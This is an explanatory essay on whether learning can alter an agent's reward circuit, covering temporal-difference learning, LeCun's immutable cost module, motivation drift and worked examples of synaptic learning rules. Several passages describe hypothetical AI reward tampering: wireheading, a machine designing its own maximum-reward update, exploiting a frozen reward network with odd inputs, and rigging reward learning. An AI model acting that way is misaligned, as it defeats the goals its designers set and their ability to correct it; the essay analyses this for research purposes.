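# Can learning change an intelligent agent's motivational system, or must that system be hardwired?

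## What a motivational system is, and where learning could change it

An agent's motivational system consists of the parts that evaluate states, actions or plans and so determine what the agent pursues. It includes hunger, the pleasure of sugar, and the score that a game-playing program tries to raise, but not knowledge of where food is. Researchers in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence disagree about whether learning can change this system. Some hold that the circuits that compute reward must be hardwired, meaning fixed by genes or a designer and never altered by the agent's own learning, because otherwise the agent could change its own motivations. Others answer that animals acquire new motives throughout their lives, and that a value system with trainable inputs can be both useful and stable.

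The disagreement arises partly because the word "motivation" covers several different mechanisms. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the processes that influence the arousal, strength and direction of behaviour, which would include much of what a brain does. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent improves by trial and error when its only guidance is a score, has more precise terms.

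### Reward, value and policy

A simple hypothetical animal has a tongue, an eye and a small brain. Sugar on its tongue rewards it from birth, with no learning. This is called innate or primary reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to processes that evolution hardwired because they mattered for reproduction. A light comes on shortly before each drop of sugar, but the animal has no innate interest in the light.

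Barto, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, separates rewards, which are objects or events that bring an animal back for more, from reward signals, which neurons produce inside the brain. The sugar is a reward. This animal's reward signal is a burst of neural activity, which we can write as 1 when sugar touches the tongue and 0 at all other times, including when the animal sees the light. The reward function is the rule that turns the situation into that number, and the neurons that carry out the rule make up the reward circuit.

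A value function is a learned prediction of future reward from a given situation. A light that signals sugar can have a high value even though the light itself gives no reward. The policy is the learned rule the animal uses to pick actions, such as "when the light comes on, turn towards the sugar spout".

Barto places the component that computes reward inside the animal's nervous system but outside the "agent", his term for the part of the animal that learns from reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the reward computation defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible convention for stating a learning problem, but it doesn't show whether learning can change the reward circuit in a brain. That circuit consists of neurons, and neurons elsewhere in the brain change with experience.

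### How value moves from the sugar to the light

The animal learns from the difference between what it predicted and what it got. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the standard formula for a single step from one situation ("now") to the following one ("next"):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

δ (delta) is the reward prediction error, and r is the reward signal that arrives during the step. V(now) is the value the animal currently assigns to the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is the value it assigns to the situation it is entering. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. It can be read as the chance of surviving each step, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten risk of dying before the next step.

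If the animal's values were exactly right, V(now) would on average equal r + γV(next), and the error would average zero. A positive error means the animal undervalued the situation it just left, and a negative error means it overvalued it. The animal corrects V(now) by adding the error multiplied by a fraction η (eta), called the learning rate.

Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.5, and let every value start at zero. The light comes at unpredictable moments, and darkness mostly leads to more darkness, so the value of darkness stays close to zero, and we treat it as exactly zero. When the light comes on in the first trial, the animal learns nothing, because δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Then the sugar arrives unexpectedly, and δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The animal adds half of that error to the value of the light, which came just before the sugar, so that value rises from 0 to 0.5.

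On the second trial, the light itself produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the animal has moved from a situation valued at 0 to one valued at 0.5. The sugar is now less surprising, with an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.75. Later trials continue in the same way.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error when the sugar arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
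|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The error has moved from the sugar to the light. If the experimenter now withholds the sugar, the error when it usually arrives is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, the same size as the sugar's original error but negative. The reward function stayed the same throughout, giving 1 for sugar and 0 for the light.

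The light has nevertheless gained some of sugar's effects on learning. As Barto explains, a rise in predicted reward can itself act as a reward in training the policy, so the animal could learn to press a lever that only switches on the light. The light can also give value to a cue that comes before it. Suppose a tone now comes before the light, and no sugar follows. On the first such trial, the error when the light comes on is 0.9, and the value of the tone rises to 0.45, although the tone has never been followed by sugar. Psychologists have long observed this effect in animals and call it second-order conditioning.

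But this acquired value does not last by itself. On the same trial, the missing sugar cuts the light's value from 1 to 0.5, and on the next trial to 0.25. From the third trial, the tone loses value too. Animals behave in a broadly similar way. Singh and colleagues note that a stimulus that has become rewarding through its link with primary reward stops being rewarding unless the two often occur together again.

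### How one signal can change many synapses

A brain does not keep its values in a table. In the usual account it stores them in the strengths of synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another, and plasticity is the lasting change of those strengths through activity or experience. In the simplest model each feature of a situation (light, tone, smell) has an input neuron with activity x and a synapse with strength w. The predicted value is the sum of all the products w × x, and after each step every synapse changes by

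Δw = η × x × δ

Because the error δ is a single number, the brain can broadcast it widely. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* assigns this role to dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across wide areas, including the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. A synapse changes only if δ is not zero and the synapse's own input was active, so a neuron that responds to the light strengthens its connection while a silent neuron for an unrelated smell does not. In models of the synapses that drive actions, the receiving neuron must also have fired, so that credit goes to the actions the animal took. Most models also let a synapse change for a short while after it was active, since the sugar comes after the light.

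An effect called blocking illustrates the gate. Experimenters train the animal until the light fully predicts the sugar, then sound a tone together with the light and give the same sugar. The tone comes before sugar every time, yet the animal learns little or nothing about it. Because the light already predicts a reward of 1, the error is zero and the strength of the tone's synapse doesn't change.

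In principle, the same rule could operate at any synapse the broadcast reaches. Modellers usually apply it to the synapses that store values and those that store the policy. The dispute over hardwiring is mostly about whether a similar rule may also operate on the synapses that produce r, the reward signal itself.

### Hardwired does not mean constant

A drop of sugar is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, and no synapse has to change to make it so. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats ran along an alley for food. Rats that were hungry in both training and testing ran consistently faster than rats that were well fed in both. Rats that trained hungry but were tested well fed slowed down immediately, without first having to learn, by eating in the alley while full, that the food had become less rewarding.

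Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, write this dependence as a formula. In its simplest form, the perceived reward is μ × r, where μ (mu) stands for the animal's current bodily need. In their example, rats normally find very salty food repellent (μ = −1), but after a diet without salt the same taste attracts them (μ = +1). For the sugar animal, μ might be 1 before a meal and 0.2 after it. The reward function then has two inputs, sugar and hunger, and the rule that combines them can stay the same for life.

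The learned parts of the agent must also receive information about its current needs. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on a grid of four rooms, each of which held one resource: water, food, sleep or work. The need for a resource grew by one at every step while the agent was elsewhere, up to a ceiling, and fell to zero when the agent entered the room. The reward equalled the need at the moment of entry. With a high ceiling, the best plan is to tour all four rooms, which earns an average of 10/3 per step, against 1 for moving back and forth between two of them. Networks that received the current needs as an input learned the tour when the ceiling was high. Of 41 networks trained without that input, only one did, even though the tour was the best plan in three quarters of the cases. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that such networks can adapt to changing needs with no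 change in synaptic strength. That is true at the moment of switching, but the networks had first learned, over a long training period, how to behave under each combination of needs.

A fairly simple way to tell whether a bodily state or learning changed an animal's motivation is to restore the earlier state. If starving the animal again immediately brings back its old enthusiasm, the bodily state was responsible. A learned change would outlast the return of hunger, and only new experience or forgetting would undo it.

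### Five places where learning can act

These terms can distinguish five things people may mean when they say that learning has changed what an agent wants.

The most modest change is to the agent's policy. A commuter discovers a quicker way to the bakery and takes it from then on. She wants the same bread as before and enjoys it just as much, though an observer might say that she "now prefers" the side street. The sugar animal's policy changes in the same way when it learns to turn towards the spout.

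A change in learned values goes somewhat deeper. Someone who has spent many good evenings at a restaurant feels pleased when they see its sign, much as the animal comes to value the light. The sign is not innately rewarding, and the pleasure will fade if the food gets worse.

Learning can also change the representations that feed a fixed reward circuit. Suppose people are born with a circuit that responds to approval from others. A traveller who learns Portuguese will start to enjoy compliments in Portuguese. The circuit follows the same rule, but the traveller has learned to recognise approval in sounds that used to be meaningless. Similarly, Barto treats a reward for novelty as part of the primary reward function, but what counts as novel depends on the agent's memories and knowledge. The same event can therefore be rewarding at first and dull once it is familiar, with no change in the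 rule.

Learning could also change the weights inside the reward circuit, or on the connections into it. Many people who hated mushrooms as children enjoy them as adults. On one reading, experience has altered the circuit, so that the same taste, at the same level of hunger, now triggers a reward signal that it did not trigger before. In the sugar animal, the equivalent would be a bitter taste whose r rises from 0 to 0.5. If only the value of the bitter taste has risen, the animal seeks it out because sugar usually follows, and loses interest when the sugar stops coming. If r itself has risen, the bitter taste can train new habits even when the animal expects no sugar. How people eat rarely shows whether the reward circuit has changed. Mushrooms may have come to predict a warm meal in good company, or people may have learned to notice a savoury flavour that was pleasant all along.

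Deliberate self-modification differs in that the agent chooses the change as an action. A smoker who wants to quit might take a drug that dulls the pleasure of nicotine because she judges, by her present motives, that she would be better off with different ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that any agent that can act on its environment in versatile enough ways could in principle change its own motives too, for example by rewriting its source code. It could also raise its reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track, which is known as wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical machine that receives software updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, with a reward function that always gives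 the maximum reward.

Defenders of hardwiring do not object to all five. One of the best known in AI is Yann LeCun, whose proposed architecture for an autonomous machine contains a "cost module" that measures discomfort, in effect reward with the sign reversed. LeCun (2022) divides the module into an immutable intrinsic cost, which holds the hardwired drives, and a trainable cost, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost and supplies subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic part as "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". The trainable part is a value function, and LeCun's design also trains a policy. Defenders of hardwiring therefore accept that an agent learns new policies and new values, and would expect any intelligent agent to do so. They object only to changing the weights within the reward circuit or on connections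 into it, whether gradually through plasticity or all at once by the agent's own decision.

Changes to representations are harder to classify. A strict version of the argument requires the synapses that feed the reward circuit to be untrainable too, but it leaves open whether the stage before them can learn. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost module takes the agent's estimate of the state of the world as input. If the machinery that produces this estimate keeps learning, an immutable cost module can come to respond to different things in the world.

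## The argument that reward circuits must be untrainable, premise by premise

The case against trainable reward circuits runs in five steps:

1. Learning changes an agent's adjustable parameters, such as the strengths of its synapses, in whatever direction brings more reward.
2. If the weights of the reward circuit, or of the synapses that feed it, are among those parameters, the reward signal can rise with no gain in the world.
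3. The agent then loses the standard that separated its good learning from its bad learning.
4. An intelligent agent must keep that standard.
5. Therefore the reward circuit and the synapses that feed it must be untrainable.

The sugar animal shows how the steps connect. Suppose a synapse from its eye to its reward circuit has no strength at birth, but learning can strengthen it. After some time, the light alone produces a reward signal of, say, 0.6. The animal can now get reward while sitting in front of a lamp and eating nothing. This is worse than the light merely acquiring a high value, because the reward signal would correct that value once the sugar stopped coming. Here the reward signal itself is wrong, and nothing else in this simple animal can correct it.

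LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, comes close to making this argument. He writes that the intrinsic cost module, which computes the machine's discomfort, "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". He explains briefly that immutability prevents a behavioural collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. By "collapse" he presumably means that a machine able to adjust its own discomfort would set it to zero and then have no reason to do anything. Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects everything specific that the paper says about the module, and the collected passages contain no further argument for the claim.

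LeCun applies his rule to the module, not to the connections that lead into it. No printed source seems to extend the rule to those connections, so the strict version above is a reconstruction. It is a fair one because, if the light contributes w × x to the reward signal, changing the weight w has the same effect on the animal whether w sits inside the reward circuit or just before it.

Informal discussions come close to the strict version. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a thread on the forum of the brain-theory company Numenta, one participant warns against letting anything modify evolved rewards, because the animal or machine would end up with different goals. *How to incorporate goals in HTM*, from the same forum, contains the milder view that an agent needs both the hardwired structures below the cortex and a flexible cortex. In *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, Tyler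 (2009) debated online with Curt Welch, who held that a reward-based learner has only one real goal, to maximise the output of its innate reward hardware. Welch regarded everything else that people call their goals as learned behaviour and learned estimates of future reward.

### Three meanings of "must"

The word "must" appears in the fourth step and again in the conclusion, and it can mean three different things.

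The conceptual version of the argument is that the reward function defines the task, so an agent that changes its reward function has taken up a different task. Similarly, a chess player who decides that losing counts as winning has not become better at chess, because the rules define what "better" means.

The requirement can be functional, meaning that an agent needs a stable reward function, set by evolution or a designer, to learn anything useful. In an online comment, casey (2010) says that motivations "have to be precisely programmed" and that in biology evolution did the programming.

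It can also be protective, meaning that a change would endanger the agent or the people around it. The warning on the Numenta forum is of this kind. LeCun's half-sentence contains two of the three meanings, since collapse would make the machine useless and drift towards bad behaviour would make it dangerous.

These meanings support different parts of the argument. The claim that the agent loses its standard relies on the conceptual meaning, because scores under the old and new reward functions don't measure the same thing. But this doesn't show that an intelligent agent must keep its old standard, since a chess player who takes up Go changes tasks without becoming less intelligent.

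The protective meaning doesn't show that learning can't change an intelligent agent's motivational system either. A machine whose goals have become terrible may still be extremely good at achieving them, and its intelligence is part of what makes it dangerous. That danger is a reason for designers to forbid such a change, not evidence that it can't happen.

The fourth step therefore depends on the functional meaning, which is a matter of degree. Values need time to catch up with rewards, so an animal could learn nothing if its rewards changed at random every minute, but it could learn perfectly well if they shifted slightly over ten years. Some roboticists even draw the opposite functional conclusion. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey, holds that an artificial value system needs both innate and acquired components and must have the plasticity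 to keep encoding feedback from its interactions. The survey uses "value system" broadly enough to include learned values, so it does not directly contradict LeCun. Still, "the agent needs stable rewards" is a much weaker claim than "the reward circuit must never learn", and the argument seems to get from the first to the second by treating the functional claim as if it were as certain as the conceptual one.

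### Whether the reward circuit lies outside the agent

The conceptual claim is usually supported by citing Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent because it treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This rule also places an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs in the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward arises and still face a hard problem, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

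The word "arbitrarily" means that the textbook's rule excludes an agent that can set its own rewards at will, but allows a reward circuit that learns. Muscles are part of the environment on this account, and an athlete can't simply choose her own strength, but exercise changes it according to the rules of physiology. Experience could likewise change a reward circuit by some fixed rule without letting the agent choose its own rewards.

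In the chapter, the boundary can also move. A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and a high-level agent's decisions may be part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces. In one exercise, readers consider where a driver's actions begin (at the pedals, at the tyres, in the muscles or in the choice of where to go) and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. In practice, according to the chapter, choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task determines where the boundary lies.

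Suppose a neuroscientist finds a plastic synapse in what she had taken to be the reward circuit. She can conclude that reward circuits learn, or she can redraw the boundary so that the synapse belongs to the agent and the "real" reward begins one stage earlier. If she always redraws the boundary, "reward circuits are untrainable" will be true by definition, whatever she finds, and she will learn nothing about brains from it.

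Several writers object to the boundary itself, some on the grounds that reward needs hardware. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that some physical thing, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game. Welch (2011) adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it could try to modify this hardware, whether we call it part of the agent or part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues more generally that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas real agents consist of parts that can be modified and can work at cross purposes. On this view, the textbook diagram is a useful idealisation, but it does not prevent an agent from modifying a physical reward circuit.

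Others ask where the reward comes from. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) argues that some states are more favourable than others, relative to the agent's goals and internal state, and that the environment doesn't "give" rewards. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) cites the textbook's remark that the reward signal is "your way of communicating to the agent" what you want, and argues that this "you" is a further agent hidden behind the other two.

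This second objection raises the question of whose standard is lost when an agent's reward circuit is trainable. If the reward function expresses a designer's wishes, the designer is the one who loses when it changes. An animal has no designer, but natural selection plays a similar role, since animals that are content to sit in front of a lamp until they starve leave few descendants. In both cases the change is a loss by a standard outside the agent, though the agent may be doing very well by its own new standard.

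*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) suggests that such disputes are hard to settle because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. It therefore lacks general tools for studying the boundary between the two.

### Learning that does not chase reward

The first step of the argument assumes that learning changes an agent's parameters so as to bring more reward. This describes policy learning well, but other kinds of learning less well. When the animal corrects the value of the light, it reduces its prediction error, often by lowering that value. A traveller picking up Portuguese may learn to tell two vowels apart just by hearing them often.

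Dennett (1974) defends the view that any complete psychology must include some version of the Law of Effect, the principle that actions followed by reward tend to recur. *Learning and Memory*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, is more sceptical about how much of learning reward explains. Some theorists claim that people who learn without outside reward must be receiving internal reward signals, and Minsky answers that this assumes what it sets out to prove. He also notes that people must already be able to do something before anyone can reward them for doing it, which makes it difficult to explain through reward how they solve hard problems. Even if Dennett is right that psychology needs the Law of Effect somewhere, it doesn't follow that every synapse obeys it.

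This matters for the second step, in which reward rises with no gain in the world. Suppose the synapse from the eye to the reward circuit grows stronger whenever its activity coincides with more reward than expected. A stronger synapse can then produce more reward, which can strengthen the synapse again, and whether this loop runs away depends on the exact equations. Now suppose the only plastic synapses in the reward circuit carry taste signals, and each one weakens when vomiting follows the taste, making that food less rewarding. A process that only increased reward would not produce this change, and the change cannot start a loop of rising reward.

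The brain may contain something similar on a shorter timescale. Monkeys and people who eat one food until they are full find that food less rewarding, while other foods keep more of their appeal. Rolls (2025) proposes that this happens through adaptation in the synapses that carry taste and visual signals to reward-value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. If he is right, some input synapses change in strength at every meal. This adaptation is temporary, so it isn't learning in the usual sense, and a defender of hardwiring can accept it. But it does show that the inputs to a reward circuit can be changeable without pushing reward upwards.

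Another problem with the second step is that reward can rise without any real gain even when the reward circuit cannot learn. A calorie-free sweetener tastes like sugar, for example, so an untrainable sugar circuit still responds to it.

Byrnes gives a more elaborate example in his criticism of LeCun. He imagines that engineers try to build kindness into the intrinsic cost module. They ask people to rate video frames for things like whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze its weights, and install it in the module. The machine later starts editing its own films and comes across strange textures that make the frozen network give absurdly high scores. It is then motivated to watch those textures on a loop. This is a thought experiment, but neural networks are well known to be able to respond wildly to unusual inputs. Making the module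 immutable would prevent the machine from getting empty reward by changing the module, but not by finding inputs like these.

Byrnes complains more broadly that LeCun says very little in his paper about what the module should contain. The protective case for immutability depends on those contents, because if the designers get the intrinsic cost wrong, a module closed to learning and to outside modification will stay wrong.

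### Hardwiring as a remedy for drifting motives

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) examines hardwiring as a way to keep artificial agents safe. It uses "motivation drift" to mean an actual change in what an agent prefers, as when someone comes to like exotic food, switches political allegiance, or goes from hating drugs to using them and back.

Herd and colleagues attribute the drift to association. A thing or an idea that predicts reward, such as money, becomes rewarding in its own right, and the agent then pursues it directly. They accept that this ability is a powerful shortcut, and they cite the neuroscientist Read Montague, who called it a human "superpower". But it also seems dangerous to them. It leads people to collect stamps and redecorate their houses while their neighbours go hungry, and they don't want a powerful machine to acquire new goals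 as unpredictably.

They write that the answer "seems simple": the agent's goals should be hardwired. The agent would then never let a predictor of reward turn into a goal. Each time it considered an action, it would work through the whole chain of consequences and check the result against its original goals. For example, it would not want money for its own sake. Before every purchase, it would work out again what the money could do for those goals.

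Herd and colleagues then raise several difficulties. The designers would have to specify exactly what they want, which is very hard for a goal like human happiness. The agent would also keep learning about the world, so a fixed goal might come to mean something different to it. And working through the full chain every time takes far more computation than using stored predictions, which is probably why people do it for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues conclude that a motivational system modelled on the human one risks motivation drift and deliberate tampering, while hardwired goals avoid the drift and reduce the tampering but risk catastrophic misinterpretation. They don't claim to know which is safer.

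Herd and colleagues' version of hardwiring is much stricter than LeCun's. LeCun's machine may let its learned predictions of discomfort guide its actions, a shortcut that Herd and colleagues' remedy forbids. The two differ because Herd and colleagues define the motivation system as whatever assigns worth to the actions an agent considers, including learned values, while LeCun places the machine's basic motives in the intrinsic cost module alone. So when a person learns to love money, Herd and colleagues call it motivation drift, but in LeCun's terms the person has the same core motives and a new prediction. The problems with computing time that Herd and colleagues raise therefore apply to their own strict remedy but hardly to LeCun's design, though the difficulty of specifying the goal affects both.

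### Choosing a change and undergoing one

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an easily pictured case in which an agent modifies its own reward system to give itself maximum reward. Most people would agree that a well-designed agent should not do this. But the argument concludes that no learning process may alter the reward circuit, which is a much broader ban.

Agents mostly do not choose what they learn. A person who gets food poisoning from oysters and can no longer bear their smell did not choose that aversion. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a participant observes that every new fact or thought changes his brain irreversibly and uncontrollably. He might read a book in favour of nihilism and stop caring about his family, yet he reads it because it is the book club's pick of the month. If the possibility of changed motives were enough to rule out a learning process, it would rule out reading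 philosophy. A defender of hardwiring would say that the book can change only his beliefs and his learned values, which is allowed. That reply is consistent, but the permitted changes are unpredictable too, so unpredictability cannot be what makes a change unacceptable.

A better argument for extending the ban from direct editing to all learning is that an agent that cannot edit its reward circuit directly may still be able to choose its experiences. If the circuit strengthens its response to any light that accompanies sugar, an intelligent animal that understood this could pair the light in its den with sugar for a week, and then enjoy the light without the sugar. It would have used learning to modify its own reward circuit, slowly and indirectly. Banning all learning in the circuit prevents this without anyone having to work out which experiences the agent can control.

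But making reward circuits untrainable isn't the only way to remove the risk that an agent will manipulate its own reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it, and finds that they may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. The paper defines two properties that a learning process should have. An "unriggable" process is one that the agent cannot steer towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. An "uninfluenceable" process works by learning facts about the environment.

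As a rough illustration, suppose a household robot does not know whether its owner wants tea or coffee, and tea is easier for it to make. If its reward function depends on what the owner says, and the robot can phrase its question so that she says "tea", the learning process is riggable. If the reward function depends instead on what she preferred before anyone asked, the robot's questions can only reveal her preference. Learning still changes the reward function that the robot works with, but the robot cannot steer that change toward tea.

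So the step from "the agent must not choose to change its motivations" to "no learning process may change them" holds only if the agent can control the experiences that train its reward circuit and can understand, or discover by trial and error, what those experiences do. A rat probably cannot plan to retrain its own sense of taste, though trial and error might take it part of the way. A machine that has read its own design documents might well plan such a change, so the case for hardwiring as protection is stronger for advanced machines than for animals.

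### The regress argument

Defenders of hardwiring also have an argument that doesn't depend on danger. To learn a good reward function, an agent needs a standard for telling better reward functions from worse ones. If it learned that standard too, it must have used an earlier one, and so on. No agent has an infinite past, so it must have started with a standard it did not learn. A learner that began with no standard would have no more reason to seek food than to seek injury. In *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurorobots*, Krichmar and Röhrbein (2015) similarly call a value system a "basic assumption" of what is good and bad for an agent.

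The argument shows that not everything can be learned, and supporters of trainable reward can agree. *Value Internalization* (2024) argues that learning plays a substantial part in determining what humans find rewarding, but it also says that any process of acquiring values needs some innate motivation and machinery.

The regress argument does not show that the unlearned part is the reward circuit. Suppose the sugar animal has a gut sensor that detects calories, and a genetic rule that strengthens the synapse from the most recent flavour to the reward circuit whenever calories arrive. At birth, the animal finds only sweetness rewarding. As it grows up, bread, nuts and cheese also come to trigger its reward signal. The regress ends at the gut sensor and the rule, which are both innate, but learning has greatly changed the synapses that feed the reward circuit.

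A defender might reply that the gut sensor is then the true reward circuit and that the flavours only have learned value. This moves the boundary of the reward circuit again, but here the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. As with the bitter taste, a learned value should fade when cheese stops bringing calories, while a lasting change in the synapse should not. If the genetic rule also weakens the synapse for any flavour that isn't followed by calories, the response to cheese would behave almost exactly like a learned value, and the disagreement would be largely about words.

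The unlearned part can also be a rule that contains no standard for ranking outcomes, such as "strengthen the connection between neurons that are active together." Such a rule can still produce useful motives if evolution kept the animals in which it happened to work well. Selection for useful motives then took place over many generations, outside any single animal.

The regress argument also requires only that the starting point be unlearned, not that it stay fixed afterward. In the exchange with Tyler, Welch proposes the reverse order, in which designers condition a machine until it has the values they want, then switch off learning in those parts of its network. He describes the result as a complex hardwired reward system, although the machine learned everything in it. The frozen network in Byrnes's thought experiment also learned before it was frozen. A circuit can provide a steady standard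 as long as it does not learn while it is in use, even if it learned earlier.

One standard may also correct another. Another participant in *AGI and Wireheading* describes working for a multinational company whose departments gamed each new measure of productivity within weeks. A separate level of the organisation took a wider view of the business and revised the local targets, so the standard for the departments' work was itself open to revision. In a brain, slow signals about health or nutrition could similarly correct a faster reward circuit. Some part of this arrangement would still have to be innate, but it could be far removed from the circuit that responds to the taste of cheese.

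### Changing tastes

The most common reply to the argument is that people change their tastes all the time without collapsing or losing the ability to learn. Some adults, for example, come to enjoy mushrooms. If intelligence required an untrainable motivational system, these changes should not happen.

Defenders answer that only learned values have changed and the innate rewards have not. Welch makes a similar argument about a food that someone enjoys one year but not the next, saying that the person's learned estimates have drifted. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives this position some support. It describes acquired (secondary) reward functions as highly dependent on the environment but strongly constrained by primary rewards.

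This answer saves the argument but narrows its conclusion. In ordinary speech, a person who used to want money and now wants to help the poor has changed her motivations. If such changes count only as changes in value, then the claim that motivation is hardwired means only that the innate sources of reward are fixed. Learning could still change almost everything that people usually mean by what someone wants.

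The answer also implies that an acquired taste should fade when the rewards behind it disappear, but some tastes seem not to. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who loses his faith but continues to believe in helping the poor, and finds new reasons to do so. They suggest that helping had acquired reinforcement value of its own. A defender can reply that gratitude and the approval of friends still reward him, or that his old values haven't had time to fade. The example is hypothetical, and without knowing what else rewards him, we can't tell which explanation is right.

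Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, thinks some rewards are too remote from biology for the defender's account to explain. Nothing in human anatomy suggests that a ball crossing a line should cause euphoria, but in football it does for millions of people. Ott concludes that agents create such high-level rewards internally, and he objects to artificial agents whose rewards are external and immutable. He adds that feedback from other cortical areas probably changes how much dopamine a stimulus will release in future.

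That last point does not settle the matter, because the same thing would happen if the reward circuit were hardwired. The sugar animal's response to the light also grew with learning, although its reward function did not change. Supporters might enjoy a goal because it predicts celebration, belonging and a good evening with friends. To refute the defender, an experimenter would need to find an acquired taste that keeps training new behaviour long after every innate reward that once accompanied it has gone.

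## What happens when the inputs to a reward circuit can learn

A reward circuit with two inputs is small enough to work through on paper, and it shows when a trainable input runs away and when it doesn't. We can write the sugar animal's circuit as

r = u + w × x

where r is the reward signal. The innate input u comes from the tongue and is 1 when sugar arrives and 0 at all other times. The input x comes from the eye and is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The synapse that carries x into the reward circuit has strength w. Experience can change w, but it can't change the effect of sugar.

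The light comes on before the sugar arrives, so if w is 0.6, the animal gets a reward signal of 0.6 when it sees the light and a signal of 1 a little later, when it tastes the sugar. The synapse can change for a short while after the light comes on, so the sugar can still affect w.

A good test of a rule for learning w is to turn on the lamp 50 times without ever giving the animal sugar. Any growth in w would then raise the animal's reward even though nothing good has happened to it. Three simple learning rules, each with a learning rate of 0.1, give very different results.

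### Fifty lights and no sugar

The most literal way to make learning "bring more reward" is gradient ascent on reward. We work out how much r would rise if w rose slightly, and then change w in proportion. Since r = u + w × x, a small increase in w raises r by x times that amount, so the rule is

change in w = 0.1 × x

Each time the light comes on, w grows by 0.1, so after 50 trials it has grown by 5. If w started at zero, the light is now five times as rewarding as sugar. Sugar doesn't appear in the rule, so w would have grown by the same amount if either sugar or a bee sting had followed the light every time.

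Reward-gated Hebbian learning looks more like something a synapse might do. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The reward gate makes the size of the change depend on the reward signal:

change in w = 0.1 × r × x

If w is exactly zero, the light alone produces no reward and nothing changes. But one chance pairing with sugar raises w to 0.1. The light then produces a reward signal equal to w even without sugar, and this signal strengthens the synapse by 10% on each trial. By the 25th trial the light is more rewarding than sugar, and after 50 trials w is 0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 11.7.

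Error correction works differently. The synapse changes according to the difference between the light's contribution and the innate input that follows the light:

change in w = 0.1 × (u − w × x) × x

If sugar always follows the light, w rises towards 1 and levels off as the difference shrinks to zero. Suppose the sugar stops once w has reached 1. Then u is 0, and each trial removes a tenth of w. After 50 trials w is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the light has lost almost all its reward.

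| Learning rule | w at the start | After 10 trials | After 25 trials | After 50 trials | Total reward from the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on reward | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 122.5 |
| Reward-gated Hebbian learning | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 11.7 | 116.4 |
| Error correction | 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 9.9 |

The last column is the total reward signal the light produced over the 50 trials, with one drop of sugar counting as 1. Under error correction, the light starts out more rewarding than in the other two cases but produces by far the least reward overall.

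The rules differ in where the training signal comes from. Under gradient ascent, the light alone strengthens its synapse, regardless of what follows it. Under the Hebbian rule, the training signal is r, which includes w × x, so a stronger synapse produces more of the signal that strengthens it. Error correction compares the light's contribution with u, which w can't affect. Whether a trainable input drifts therefore depends on the signal that trains it.

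A small change to the Hebbian rule can stop the runaway. If the synapse also loses 15% of its strength on every trial, w shrinks by 5% per trial without sugar instead of growing by 10%. With sugar on every trial, w settles at a stable value of 2, which makes the light twice as rewarding as the sugar it predicts. If the synapse loses only 5% per trial, the runaway returns. An upper limit on w helps less, because the light would end up stuck at the highest reward the synapse can produce.

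In another variant, the gate depends only on the innate input, so the change in w is 0.1 × u × x. Ten pairings with sugar raise w from 0 to 1. If the sugar then stops, w stays at 1 no matter how many trials follow. The synapse doesn't strengthen itself, but it also never weakens, so the animal gains a permanent new source of reward.

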